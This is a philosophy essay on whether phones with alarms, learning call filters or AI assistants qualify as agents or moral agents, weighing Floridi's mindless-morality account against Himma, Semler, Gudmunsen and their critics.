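The strongest case for the phone is how it manages its battery, which looks a lot like the way a hungry animal saves its strength. When the charge falls to 20%, a typical phone shows a warning. It may then dim its screen and limit background app activity, and it switches off before the battery is completely empty to protect the battery from damage.

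But the phone does not make or repair the parts it protects. If it lies in a drawer for a month with a flat battery, its case and chips stay as they were, and it works again once someone charges it. A bacterium whose chemistry stops soon begins to break down, unless it can form a spore. The phone does contain a small loop, since the battery powers the circuit that protects it, but the loop builds neither the battery nor the circuit. Whether the SIM card or the protective cover counts as part of the phone also depends mostly on what its makers and owner find convenient.

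The phone comes closer to being a source of the exchange, because dimming its screen changes how fast the phone loses energy. On a strict reading it still does not qualify, since Barandiaran and colleagues say that the agent as a whole must drive itself rather than be controlled by a separate module inside it. The phone's power-saving program is such a module, with thresholds that do not depend on the state of the rest of the phone.

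The norm is the weakest part of the case for counting the phone as an agent. Engineers set the low-battery warning at 20% because owners dislike being cut off, and they could have set it at 5% or left it out. An owner who ignores the warning misses her calls, but the phone is not harmed. The phone also does not charge itself. An owner who plugs it in is like a mother cat warming her kitten, except that the kitten needs the warmth for its own sake.

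None of this excludes machines in principle, since a machine could qualify if its activities sustained the processes that produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency on this account, which it reads as requiring a metabolism. However, Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They allow that other networks of processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, might sustain themselves in a similar way. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) extends the idea from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

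The account was also meant to make agency independent of the observer's choices, but it only partly succeeds. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition that the agent alters or as an ordinary part of the exchange. The membrane is a better reason to think that a bacterium's agency does not depend only on how an observer sees it.

### Theories that admit machines

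Some philosophers respond by changing the theory of action. Striano, who wants to grant agency to any artificial entity, draws on Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. For Striano, an action is purposeful behaviour that resolves conflicts within a system and keeps it in temporary balance by passing on information. Such an action does not require mental states.

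Striano separates automatic machines, which follow instructions set in advance, from autonomous ones, which use feedback to change their behaviour. The alarm is automatic, while a keyboard that learns which suggestions its owner taps is autonomous to some degree. All three test phones seem to qualify as agents, though with different degrees of autonomy.

The difficulty with Striano's definition is the word "purposeful". Striano says that an AI system's inner purpose is algorithmic thinking, meaning that it solves problems in a finite number of steps and adjusts its strategies to the results. He explains how the system pursues a goal, but not why the goal is its own. Barandiaran and colleagues would ask what makes a result a success for the keyboard itself, and the only answer seems to be the engineers' scoring rule. Striano's definition may be useful for describing how people and machines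 affect each other, but it does not show that phones act in Davidson and Himma's sense.

Other proposals could admit some devices and exclude others. The philosopher Jen Semler argues that a thing can act without being conscious, according to a summary of her article by the research group MINT Lab. If she is right, a phone's lack of consciousness does not rule it out, but it must still meet any other requirements for action. *Artificial Moral Patients* argues that "true intentional systems" must be "systematically flexible", and it names artificial personal assistants as one area where such systems might develop. An alarm that can only compare two times would presumably fail this test, but a future assistant might pass it.

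### What an assistant changes

Suppose the diner asks her phone's assistant for a ride home, and it finds no cars in one taxi app and opens another. Her intention explains why it is looking for a car, and the designers' intention explains why it can operate apps. But neither she nor the designers had any intention about the second app. "It opened the other app to find a car" helps explain a step that no person planned, which was not true of the birthday message.

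Whether that makes the step an intentional action depends on what it takes to have an intention. Followers of Dennett can say that it does, as long as the description predicts well. Most supporters of the standard theory think the assistant must also have internal states that represent the ride and the missing cars, and that these states must cause the tap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have such states.

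The assistant can also answer Anscombe's question. Asked why it opened the second app, it may reply that the first had no cars. A language model could produce that reply whatever had caused the tap, so the reply alone is weak evidence of the cause. An engineer could test the explanation by repeating the request with cars available in the first app. If the assistant then didn't open the second app, that would support its explanation, because the missing cars would have made a difference to what it did. But temperature also makes a difference to what a thermostat does, so the result would not show that the assistant had a belief about the cars.

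Davidson thought that having beliefs requires language. This gives an easy reason to exclude a dog, but no longer a phone, because phones can now produce sentences. It does not follow from his view, however, that producing sentences is enough for having beliefs.

An assistant's mistakes are also weaker evidence that it is an agent than they seem. If the diner asks for two coffees and the assistant orders twelve, nobody intended to order twelve. One could say that the diner ordered them unintentionally, as Davidson unintentionally spilled coffee he thought was tea. Or one could say that the order was not her action at all, as the spill was not Davidson's action when somebody jiggled his hand. Neither answer requires the assistant to be an agent, because the jiggling could also be caused by something that isn't one, such as a lurching train.

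On the biological account, the assistant is hardly a better candidate for agency than the alarm. It runs on the same battery, in a phone that it did not build and does not repair, and sometimes on a company's servers. If it fails to find a taxi, the diner is stranded, but the assistant's own processes continue as before.

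## Is causing good or harm enough to make an agent a moral agent?

When the learning phone's filter silenced the call from the hospital, the owner lost her chance to speak to her father before his operation. To anyone who can't see its code, the phone is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, so on Floridi's account it is an agent. It has also done something that matters morally, which Floridi thinks is enough to make it a moral agent.

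His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil.
2. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it can perform morally qualifiable actions.
3. Some devices are agents and can perform such actions.
4. Therefore, some devices are moral agents.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Himma would reject the third, because he thinks a device without intentional states performs no actions. But most of the dispute is about the second premise, a definition that Floridi means to be neutral between ethical theories. People who judge actions by their results and people who judge them by the intentions behind them can both agree that a killing is open to moral judgement.

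The argument doesn't explain what moral evil is. In their 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders define an evil action as one that severely and unnecessarily damages, or can damage, the welfare of whatever it affects. They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system, and they want to allow for evil done to data and software. By this definition, a filter that lets a sales call through has done nothing evil, but one that blocks a call from a hospital plausibly has.

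The word "can" makes the second premise very easy to satisfy. A filter qualifies if it could block an important call, even if it never has. Even the learning keyboard qualifies if it belongs to an agent. Suppose the owner is texting her sister about a child's medicine, the keyboard suggests "two" where she means "one", and she taps the suggestion without looking. It is hard to think of a learning program people rely on that could never contribute to something bad, so almost every agent that meets Floridi's three conditions will also be a moral agent.

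### A killing and a cure on film

Floridi supports his definition with a thought experiment. A security camera in a hospital films two figures, H and W. Both record facts about a patient's health, change the temperature of her room without being prompted, and revise their procedures when a treatment succeeds or fails. Suppose that H kills the patient and W cures her. Floridi then reveals that one of them is human and the other is a machine, and asks whether we can tell which is which. If we can't, he says, we should agree that some machines are moral agents.

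But we can't tell them apart because Floridi has chosen a level of abstraction that leaves out whatever separates them. The same camera would not show the difference between a nurse who knowingly injects a fatal dose and one who does so because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle, yet that difference matters morally.

Floridi can reply that the difference affects whether each nurse is to blame, which he treats as a later question, and that both nurses are moral agents either way. That is true, but they are also moral agents on the standard account, because of facts about them that the camera doesn't record. The example shows that a person and a machine might look alike on film. It gives no independent reason to think that this is enough for moral agency, which is what someone who doubts the second premise questions.

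### The blocked call and the failed call

The learning phone is a moral agent on Floridi's account, at least for its owner, because it is an agent and its filter can block an important call. The phone with an assistant also qualifies, because it could find an open pharmacy at midnight or order the wrong medicine.

The basic phone does not qualify as a moral agent. Suppose a man with chest pains dials the emergency number on one, and a bug makes the phone crash before the call connects. This is probably a worse outcome than the missed call from the hospital. But the basic phone follows the same rules whatever happens to it, so it isn't adaptable, which means it isn't an agent and can't be a moral agent. This doesn't contradict Floridi's account, because he does not intend moral agency to depend on the amount of harm. But it raises the question of why learning should make a moral difference.

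One possible reason is that learning weakens the makers' control. The makers could have found the crash before anyone bought the phone, since the same input in the same state always produces it. But the engineers who wrote the filter did not choose its scores, and they could not have known that this owner would mark six sales calls from numbers that began with the same digits as the hospital's.

Floridi and Sanders make a similar point when they compare some artificial agents to tools and others to children. They accept that the evil caused by pollution is really human evil, because pollution depends directly on what people do. They think a program whose behaviour no longer follows from its makers' decisions is more like a grown child, whose parents are not normally blamed for what the child does. They also compare programs that make random choices to a coin, since whoever gives someone a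 coin is hardly responsible for the decisions that person makes by tossing it.

This is a reason to care about adaptability, but it concerns what the engineers could foresee, so it bears on their responsibility and does not show that the filter has acquired a moral standing that the crashing phone lacks. Even the point about the engineers is disputable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that a program's designer keeps strong moral responsibility even if the program can rewrite every rule that controls it. An engineer who releases a filter that learns from its users knows it will end up with scores nobody has checked, and she can plan for that, for instance by making it unable to block hospitals.

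Another possible reason is that an adaptable device can improve. The owner can unmark the sales numbers, and the filter will probably let the hospital through next time. But the company can correct the basic phone by sending it new software, and this fix will last longer because the basic phone won't learn to make the mistake again.

The requirement to adapt also fits badly with the examples that led Floridi and Sanders to speak of artificial evil. In one, a computer monitor restarts during an operation because its software is not fully compatible with other programs in use, which puts the patient at greater risk. In another, a traffic jam delays an ambulance until someone dies. Neither needs to learn anything to cause harm. The man's crashing phone closely resembles the monitor, so it causes artificial evil according to the 2001 paper, but it isn't a moral agent according to the later theory.

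### Good at 5 per cent, evil at 3

Floridi also wants to say when an artificial agent is morally good and when it is evil. He uses a threshold function, which takes the values of everything the observer records and returns another value, usually a number. People agree beforehand on the highest acceptable value, which he calls the tolerance. If x(t) stands for the recorded values at time t, f for the threshold function and τ for the tolerance, the agent is morally good if

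f(x(t)) ≤ τ at every time t

According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is morally evil if even one of its actions violates the threshold.

For the hospital thermostat, Floridi suggests measuring the distance between patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, he suggests the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. He and Sanders had earlier counted a filter's action as bad if it sorted any message wrongly, but he now thinks allowing some errors is more realistic for a filter that is still learning.

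The same measure works for phone calls. Suppose that 200 calls reach the learning phone in a year. Its filter blocks 3 calls that the owner wanted and lets through 5 that she didn't. Its error rate is

(3 + 5) / 200 = 0.04, or 4%

The same filter with the same record is morally good if people have agreed on a tolerance of 5% and evil if they have agreed on 3%. Floridi accepts that people choose the tolerance by exercising their ethical judgement. But then the moral part of the verdict comes entirely from them, and the phone contributes only the 4% figure.

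People also have to decide when to start counting. If the filter made 2 of its 8 mistakes in its first 20 calls, its error rate was then 10%, which already exceeded a 5% tolerance. Since the definition applies "at every time", the later improvement would not make the filter good. Floridi avoids this problem in his example of Menace, the matchbox machine, by allowing it a number of practice games first, but somebody has to choose that number too.

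The error rate also leaves out how bad each mistake is. A more cautious filter might block no wanted calls but let through 10 unwanted ones, and the owner might think that missing a wanted call is as bad as answering 50 sales calls.

| | Wanted calls blocked | Unwanted calls let through | Error rate | Cost, in sales calls answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning phone's filter | 3 | 5 | 4% | 155 |
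| Cautious filter | 0 | 10 | 5% | 10 |

With a tolerance of 4%, the first filter counts as good and the cautious one as evil, although the owner would much prefer the cautious one. Even her weights are too crude, because a call from the hospital gets the same weight as a reminder from the dentist.

This is a fault in the example, not in the general definition. An engineer could choose a threshold function that counts a blocked hospital call as a thousand errors. But choosing the weights is another moral judgement that people make before the calculation starts. Floridi and Sanders accept something similar in 2001. Deleting data is bad if a virus destroys useful files and good if a program clears away files nobody can reach, and they say that someone has to make this value judgement before mathematics can help.

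Another problem is that a threshold function works just as well for things that aren't agents. If the basic phone fails to connect 2 of 200 calls, its failure rate is 1%, and one could compare this with a tolerance in the same way. Manufacturers do this for light bulbs. The calculation usefully measures reliability in matters people care about, but it is odd to call a bulb evil for failing too often.

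Floridi uses moral words in a sense far from their usual one when he discusses Menace. He imagines a company that uses a program like Menace as the opponent in a computer game. He says the program behaves unethically if it still loses after enough practice, because players would win too easily and the game might sell badly. Most people would call that a weak product, and would look for unethical behaviour in how the company treats its customers.

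The method is even harder to apply to human beings. Someone who lies in only 4% of her conversations is not morally good just because her friends tolerate lies in 5% of them, since it matters what she lied about and why. Floridi does not claim to have a formula for people. He thinks that thresholds for moral agents in general are only partly measurable and that people usually settle them by some kind of consensus.

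### No goals, no intentions, no freedom

Floridi considers several reasons for denying that H and W could both be moral agents. Each is based on something the human has and the machine supposedly lacks.

He spends least time on the objection that artificial agents have no goals. An observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of things the camera records, and the machine would show it too. This answers people who think machines can't *behave* as if they had goals, but not those who think the goal must be the machine's own, as a bacterium's need for food is its own, because a camera can't record whose goal it is.

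A more serious objection is that an artificial agent doesn't intend to do anything. Floridi replies that we cannot reliably observe anyone's intentions, so a definition of moral agency should not depend on them. An agent that takes part in what he calls the moral game is a moral agent, whether or not it knows it is playing. Its intentions matter only later, when we ask whether it is responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still count human beings as moral agents if they turned out to be zombies with no thoughts or feelings, because they would still increase or reduce welfare in the world.

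Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, answer that something can be important even if it is hard to know about. Nobody directly feels another person's pain, yet how we ought to treat people depends heavily on whether they are in pain. They also point out that many moral and legal concepts, such as commitment, goodwill and malice, refer to states of mind. A court has good reason to ask whether a driver hit someone on purpose, even though it may get the answer wrong.

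The remark about consequentialists doesn't help Floridi much either. A storm lowers welfare, but a consequentialist doesn't have to call it a moral agent. If affecting welfare were enough to make zombies moral agents, storms would be moral agents too. Floridi excludes earthquakes by requiring agents to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but a consequentialist who cares only about results has no obvious reason to add those requirements.

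Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think Floridi has overlooked the difference between acting and merely behaving. They give the example of a system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients. Its decisions can have serious moral consequences, but it processes information without understanding what justice or harm is. On their view, its behaviour matters morally but is not a moral act. This argument depends on the standard theory of action, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that theory. It does show that the phrase "capable of morally qualifiable action" is not neutral, because people who disagree about what an action is will also disagree about which devices the phrase covers.

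Floridi says that artificial agents are free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that humans are certainly free in at least that sense. He adds that the agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive.

The call filter could have done otherwise in the sense that it would have let the hospital's call through if the number had received a lower score. But a thermostat would also have left the heating off if the room had been warmer, and nobody takes this to show that the thermostat is free. By using the word "chosen", the reply assumes that the filter makes choices, which is the point in dispute. Randomness doesn't show that it does, because a tossed coin is also unpredictable. An engineer who knew the filter's scores that day could have predicted that it would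 block the call, so whether the filter counts as non-deterministic depends on how much the observer records.

Floridi deliberately uses a weak sense of freedom to stay out of the debate about free will. His reply therefore shows only that artificial agents are free in this weak sense, and people who raise the objection usually have a stronger sense in mind.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi thinks the only strong objection among these is that an artificial agent cannot be morally responsible for what it does. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame one. If an iPhone app does harm, people should redesign it, but this doesn't punish the app, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river that floods.

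He separates two reasons for not holding an agent responsible. Doing so may be unfair, for example because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, or it may make no sense to hold that kind of thing responsible at all. The objection is that it makes no sense to hold artificial agents responsible, so it makes no sense to call them moral agents either.

Floridi answers by distinguishing accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a morally good or evil effect if it is the source of that effect. To be responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states. The call filter is therefore accountable for the missed call but not responsible for it. This distinction separates finding the source of a good or evil effect from deciding whether anyone deserves praise or blame. Floridi thinks his opponents merge these two tasks deliberately, because they consider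 it empty to call something a moral agent if it can't be responsible. In his view, they wrongly assume that everything we might say about how agents should behave comes down to responsibility, a mistake he calls a "juridical fallacy".

"Accountable" is an unfortunate word here. In ordinary English, an accountable person owes others an explanation, as a minister is accountable to parliament. The filter owes nobody an explanation and couldn't give one. Floridi uses the word to mean something close to causing a result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions, one of which is a causal connection. Floridi takes roughly that one condition, limits it to agents and to results that matter morally, and treats it as sufficient for moral agency.

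He defends the distinction with three examples.

Parents tell a small child that it was wrong to hit her brother, although she is not yet responsible for her actions. Floridi concludes that they treat her as a moral agent without holding her responsible. But parents say this largely because the child is beginning to understand it. They want her to see that she hurt her brother and eventually to care about it without their help. When the phone's owner unmarks a number, she changes what the filter will do, but she isn't trying to make it understand anything. Floridi sees that children might be a special case because they are potentially responsible, so he turns to animals.

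Floridi gives the example of a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker and saves his life. The search is a game to the dog, and the dog doesn't deserve moral credit as a human rescuer would. Floridi thinks it is still right to call the dog a moral agent because it is the source of something good. His example shows that an agent can do a great deal of good without being responsible for it. But most people already think a dog is an agent, because it wants things and tries to get them, so the example can't show that a phone is one too. It is also unclear what the word "moral" adds. The handler can say that the dog found the walker, reward it and train it for the next search, and calling it a moral agent makes none of this easier.

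In the Greek myth, Oedipus tried to avoid killing his father but killed him without recognizing him, then unknowingly married his mother. Floridi says that Oedipus was the source of these evils but was not responsible for them, and that this makes the story tragic. He concludes that Oedipus is a moral agent without responsibility.

The Oedipus example supports a weaker conclusion than Floridi needs. Oedipus is an adult who can understand moral demands and answer for most of what he does, so on the standard account he is a moral agent with an excuse for these particular acts. That account requires a moral agent to be *able* to be responsible for acts, not to be responsible for every act. The example therefore shows only that a moral agent need not be responsible for everything it causes. To count the phone as a moral agent, Floridi needs to show that something incapable of responsibility can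 be one. Oedipus is also horrified when he finds out what he has done, and blinds himself, whereas the filter would not feel guilty if its owner told it that it had silenced the hospital.

### Who chooses the level?

Other critics object to using levels of abstraction to settle a moral question. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises both this approach and the threshold functions. The best-known version of the objection is in Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008). According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, Johnson and Miller hold that morality already belongs to a particular level of abstraction, with its own concepts and criteria. Floridi assumes that we can raise the level until machines qualify, but he gives no independent standard for choosing the level, so his argument is circular.

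A game of chess, for example, can be described as wooden objects moving on a board. At that level, knocking over a piece with a sleeve is the same kind of event as capturing it. The description is accurate, but it is not a description of chess, because the rules of chess distinguish captures from accidents. Johnson and Miller can say that morality likewise distinguishes what people do on purpose from what they merely cause, so a description that omits this difference leaves out morality.

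Floridi would answer that moral practice involves more than assigning fault. We sometimes care about sources of good and evil without caring whether anyone is to blame, as the examples of the dog and Oedipus suggest. This reply has some force, but it supports at most a level of abstraction at which people identify harmful and helpful causes. It doesn't show that we should call everything identified there a moral agent.

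Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi moves from "this system is an agent at one level of abstraction" to "this system really is a moral agent". They say that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind. Floridi could fairly reply that he never uses "really" this way. He says explicitly that a thing is an agent only relative to a level, and he never claims that the car has a mind. But the criticism fits his use of H and W better. There he starts with what a camera shows and concludes that the class of moral agents must include machines, without mentioning a level.

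Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri argue that the standard account excludes many human beings, such as babies and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease, because it requires certain abilities and not just membership of the human species. This is their reply to a defender of Floridi who might suspect these critics of simple prejudice in favour of human beings.

Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, argue by contrast that Floridi concedes too much. They call his retreat from responsibility to accountability "a hasty surrender" because he assumes that artificial agents have no minds. They start from the theory that human minds include some of the tools people think with, so that a phone's contact list might be part of its owner's memory. They suggest that if a mind can be made partly of gadgets, perhaps it can be made entirely of them. They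 claim only that this is possible if the theory and some further assumptions are correct. If they are right, a future device might be a moral agent in the full sense, but that would be because it had a mind, so it would not support Floridi's case for morality without one.

### What the words "moral agent" add

Suppose we replace "artificial moral agent" wherever Floridi uses it with "cause of good or harm that learns and that people can correct". If his practical proposals still hold, the original phrase added little to them.

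He proposes that people should censure a harmful artificial agent in stages, first monitoring and modifying it, then cutting it off from other systems, and finally deleting it without keeping a copy. He notes that antivirus programs already do something similar when they repair, quarantine or delete infected files. Nobody considers an infected file a moral agent, so these steps don't require their target to be one. The owner of the learning phone could reset its filter or switch it off without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

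He also suggests that artificial agents could follow a code of ethics. He reviews the 1992 code of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, and thinks almost all of its guidelines for behaviour make sense for software. They do make sense as a specification of what engineers should build. But an ACM member can read a guideline, disagree with it and decide to follow it anyway, while a call filter can only meet the specification or fail to meet it.

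The advantage Floridi stresses most is that his view lets us stop looking for a guilty person when there isn't one. This is valuable. The owner acted reasonably in marking six sales calls, and the engineers may have tested their rule carefully. We should be able to say that something bad happened, that the filter caused it, and that nobody deserves blame. But we can say this without calling the filter a moral agent, just as an investigator can report that a bridge collapsed because of a flaw nobody could have detected without calling the bridge one. The filter's makers would also benefit if we stopped looking for a guilty person too soon.

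Supporters can say that the wider usage at least draws attention to what devices do. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues observe that philosophers and sociologists of technology increasingly describe AI systems as moral agents. They focus on three thinkers, including Floridi. Brey (2014) thinks such views offer important insights but obscure the differences between artefacts and human moral agents. He prefers to say that artefacts have moral roles. Misselhorn takes a middle position, holding that at least some artificial systems can be moral agents "in a basic sense" but agreeing with Moor that they fall short of full ethical agents.

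Floridi's phrase conveys slightly more than "cause of good or harm that can be corrected", because it implies that the device's behaviour changes with experience. An engineer will want to know that, but the word "learns" is enough to convey it. The phrase gives no reason to think that the device understands a moral demand or could deserve blame, as Floridi agrees. Calling the phone a moral agent "in a basic sense" won't mislead anyone if the meaning is explained every time, but it would be simpler to say that the filter learns from its owner and can block important calls.

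## What moral agency requires on the standard account, and what a phone lacks

If a receptionist had hung up on the hospital, the phone's owner could have asked him why, and he could have apologised or defended himself. She might also shout at her call filter, but she would probably feel silly afterwards. The standard account of moral agency reflects this difference by requiring that a moral agent be able to answer to moral standards.

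Himma holds that moral agency requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He says philosophers generally think that both conditions are necessary and that together they are sufficient.

### Free choice

Himma says that "at the very least" a free agent must be the direct cause of what it does. In his example, A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, so B does not freely choose what he does next.

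The drug works inside B's body, so a cause can be inside someone without being his choice. So the basic phone doesn't choose to ring just because the program that makes it ring is inside it. When the clock reaches seven, nothing in the phone can stop the program. Similarly, the learning phone's filter produces scores that come partly from its own history, but it blocks every call that scores above a limit and can't decide to make an exception.

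The assistant looks freer, since it may open one taxi app or another and can decline a request. An engineer would say that fixed numbers, and perhaps a random draw, determine each of these outputs. But if that rules out free choice, people may not have it either, because earlier events in their brains may determine what they do. Compatibilist philosophers hold that a person can still be free if she has the right kind of control over her acts. On one common version, she has it if she would have acted differently given a good reason to. Whether the assistant is free in this sense depends on which reasons it can recognise, and so on Himma's other capacity.

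### Knowing right from wrong

Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities.

A moral agent needs an adequate grasp of concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible". The basic phone has no grasp of them. The learning phone's keyboard may suggest "wrong" after "that was", but it would suggest a nonsense word just as readily if the owner typed that word often enough. The assistant is harder to judge. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that having concepts may require being able to recombine them, so that someone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute". She adds that an agent with moral concepts should be able to tell moral rules from conventions. An assistant can recombine words in this way and explain why breaking a promise is worse than wearing pyjamas to a wedding, but Semler doubts that using words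 correctly is enough for having the concepts.

A moral agent must also grasp basic moral principles, such as the principle that it is wrong to hurt people on purpose unless they have done something to warrant it. Most phones let anyone call emergency services without unlocking the screen. The engineers grasped the moral principle behind this rule, but a basic phone would just as reliably follow a rule that blocked emergency calls. The learning phone can pick up that its owner wants her father's calls, but that is a fact about her preferences, not a moral principle. The assistant can state the principle about hurting people and discuss whether self-defence is an exception.

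The third ability is seeing which facts make a rule relevant. Himma's example is seeing that rules about harm apply to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger. The basic phone's alarm registers only the time. The learning phone's filter registers the caller's number, so when it blocked the hospital, it had no access to the most important fact, that a man was about to have an operation. Semler's Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), gives the similar example of a robot vacuum cleaner that responds to something morally important when it avoids bumping into people, but treats them exactly as it treats table legs.

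The assistant can often identify which facts matter when asked, but it is less clear that it would notice them unprompted. Suppose the diner asks it to order a walnut cake for a party, and her phone contains a message about a guest's severe nut allergy. A person who knew both facts would say something. Semler thinks a morally sensitive system would have to notice such facts reliably, whatever task it was doing. It would not have to monitor for them constantly, since people don't notice them while asleep.

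Finally, a moral agent must be able to apply the rules to clear cases, such as judging that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. Nobody can ask the basic phone or the learning phone's keyboard and filter about such a case, but the assistant would almost certainly answer correctly.

| | Basic phone | Learning phone | Phone with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely | No | No | Disputed |
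| Has moral concepts | No | No | Uses the words correctly |
| Grasps basic principles | No | No | Can state and discuss them |
| Sees which facts matter | No | No | Often, when asked |
| Applies rules to clear cases | No | No | Yes, in words |

The standard account therefore excludes the basic phone and the learning phone regardless of one's view of consciousness, but whether it excludes the assistant could depend on that view.

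### Pride, shame and punishment

Himma argues that moral agency presupposes consciousness. He thinks it is rational to praise, reward, censure or punish only beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame, and only a conscious being can feel anything. It would therefore be irrational to censure a phone unless it was conscious, however sophisticated its computations were.

This fits many ordinary cases. Parents scold a child partly to make her feel bad about what she did, and prison is a punishment partly because prisoners mind being there.

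The weakest step in the argument is the claim that blameworthiness requires feeling. Punishing something that can't suffer may be pointless, but that doesn't show that it did nothing blameworthy. Suppose an illness leaves a surgeon unable to feel pride or shame, and she then takes a bribe to move a patient up the waiting list, knowing that this is wrong. Most people would blame her, even though the blame won't make her ashamed. The example doesn't refute Himma, because the surgeon is still conscious of other things, but it suggests that blame depends more on what she knew and chose than on how she will feel about being blamed. Semler makes a similar point about praise. If the purpose of praising an agent is to make it happy, praise is wasted on one that feels nothing, but that agent may still be praiseworthy for helping a stranger because it was right.

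Himma also says that free choice and knowledge of right and wrong are together sufficient for moral agency. If so, to maintain that moral agency requires consciousness, he has to show that no unconscious thing could have both, and the argument about punishment doesn't show this directly.

### The same capacities without consciousness

Semler imagines that we are building a robot and can give it everything a moral agent needs except consciousness. She uses "consciousness" to mean that there is something it is like to be in a mental state. She then asks whether the robot would have to lack any capacity that moral agency plausibly requires.

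The robot would need the beliefs, desires and intentions that the standard theory of action requires, but Semler argues that none of these has to be felt. Someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything.

The robot would also need moral concepts. Pain seems the most difficult, since the robot wouldn't know what pain feels like. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to work out its obligations.

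She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts, which she illustrates with a man choosing his way home. He can take a short route that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would not. He has to notice the possible injury, count it as a reason against the short route, and be able to take the long route because of it. Feelings often help people do this, but feelings such as fear or self-interest can also pull them towards the wrong choice.

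Semler's case is weakest on moral understanding. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has argued that a competent moral agent must have some sense of pleasure and pain, though it needn't have experienced every kind of pain. Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine what suffering is like for an octopus. Véliz can answer that we are relying on our knowledge of what suffering is like for us. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She challenges the view that moral agency requires consciousness but does not refute it.

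Semler's view doesn't count phones as they are now as moral agents. She says cash machines and simple chatbots still aren't moral agents, and the basic phone and the learning phone fail for the same reasons. Her thesis argues that language models fail too, largely because of how companies train them. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Semler compares the trained model to a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does the right thing, but not for a moral reason. If the raters had liked sexist answers, the model would have learned to give those.

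One could say much the same about children, who learn to share partly because adults praise them for it. A woman who first shared her toys to please her parents may now share her food because other people are hungry, so how someone learned to do something doesn't settle why she does it now. A model also doesn't look up anyone's ratings when it answers a question. Semler answers that children come to reflect critically on the principles they were taught, while language models trained on ratings do not seem able to. This is a reasonable way to distinguish them, but it is a claim about what the systems can do, and the experiments she cites used models from 2024 or earlier.

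### Responding to moral reasons on one's own account

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also rejects the consciousness requirement. He argues that people competently judge what is and isn't a moral agent without knowing which non-human things are conscious. He instead requires intentional states, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy.

He thinks a state is intentional if it plays the role of a belief or an aim. This standard is easy to meet, so he counts word processors, robot vacuum cleaners and chatbots as agents, though not hammers or thermometers. A word processor qualifies partly because feedback changes its internal rules, so the learning phone should qualify too. The basic phone probably shouldn't, because its rules don't change.

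Responsiveness to moral reasons is much harder to achieve. Gudmunsen says that a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons in general, and the lowest standard he considers uncontroversial is roughly a typical human's ability to do so. If the engineers changed the learning phone's filter to let every hospital call through, the phone would respond to one moral reason at most. Gudmunsen also treats moral agency as a lasting status that a person keeps even when tied up and unable to act, so a device cannot be a moral agent for one act and not for the next.

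The assistant responds to many more considerations than the filter, but Gudmunsen doubts the responses are its own. He argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons by deferring to human moral judgements, but that it would not then be responsible for what it did. A clerk who took every moral question to her manager and always followed his advice might never do anything wrong, but the good judgement would be the manager's. Gudmunsen also thinks designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, though he allows that some special kinds of design might provide it.

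The more closely the assistant's makers train it to give answers that people approve of, the less those answers are its own. But if they let it develop its own values, they have little reason to expect good ones. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising solution to this problem is to let artificial organisms evolve until they respond to moral reasons without anyone having designed them to. Companies don't make phones this way and have no obvious reason to.

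### Leaving autonomy out

The requirement of autonomy is disputed. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon criticises the computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who separate two meanings of the word. A machine is autonomous in the engineering sense if it can operate without human control. A being is autonomous in the moral sense only if it freely chooses how to act, and Johnson and Noorman reserve this kind of autonomy for humans. Tollon thinks we should stop calling machines autonomous in the engineering sense, and that the problems the moral sense causes outweigh its usefulness.

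Tollon objects that the engineering sense misdescribes how people build machines. Engineers prepare a system, run it, find a fault, and then prepare and run it again. If the system is intelligent, much of the credit belongs to this joint effort. Phones are a good example, since their makers keep sending them corrections. But the objection proves less than Tollon needs, because a system can be corrected repeatedly and still act on its own in between, just as a pilot who regularly returns to the simulator for training still flies the plane herself.

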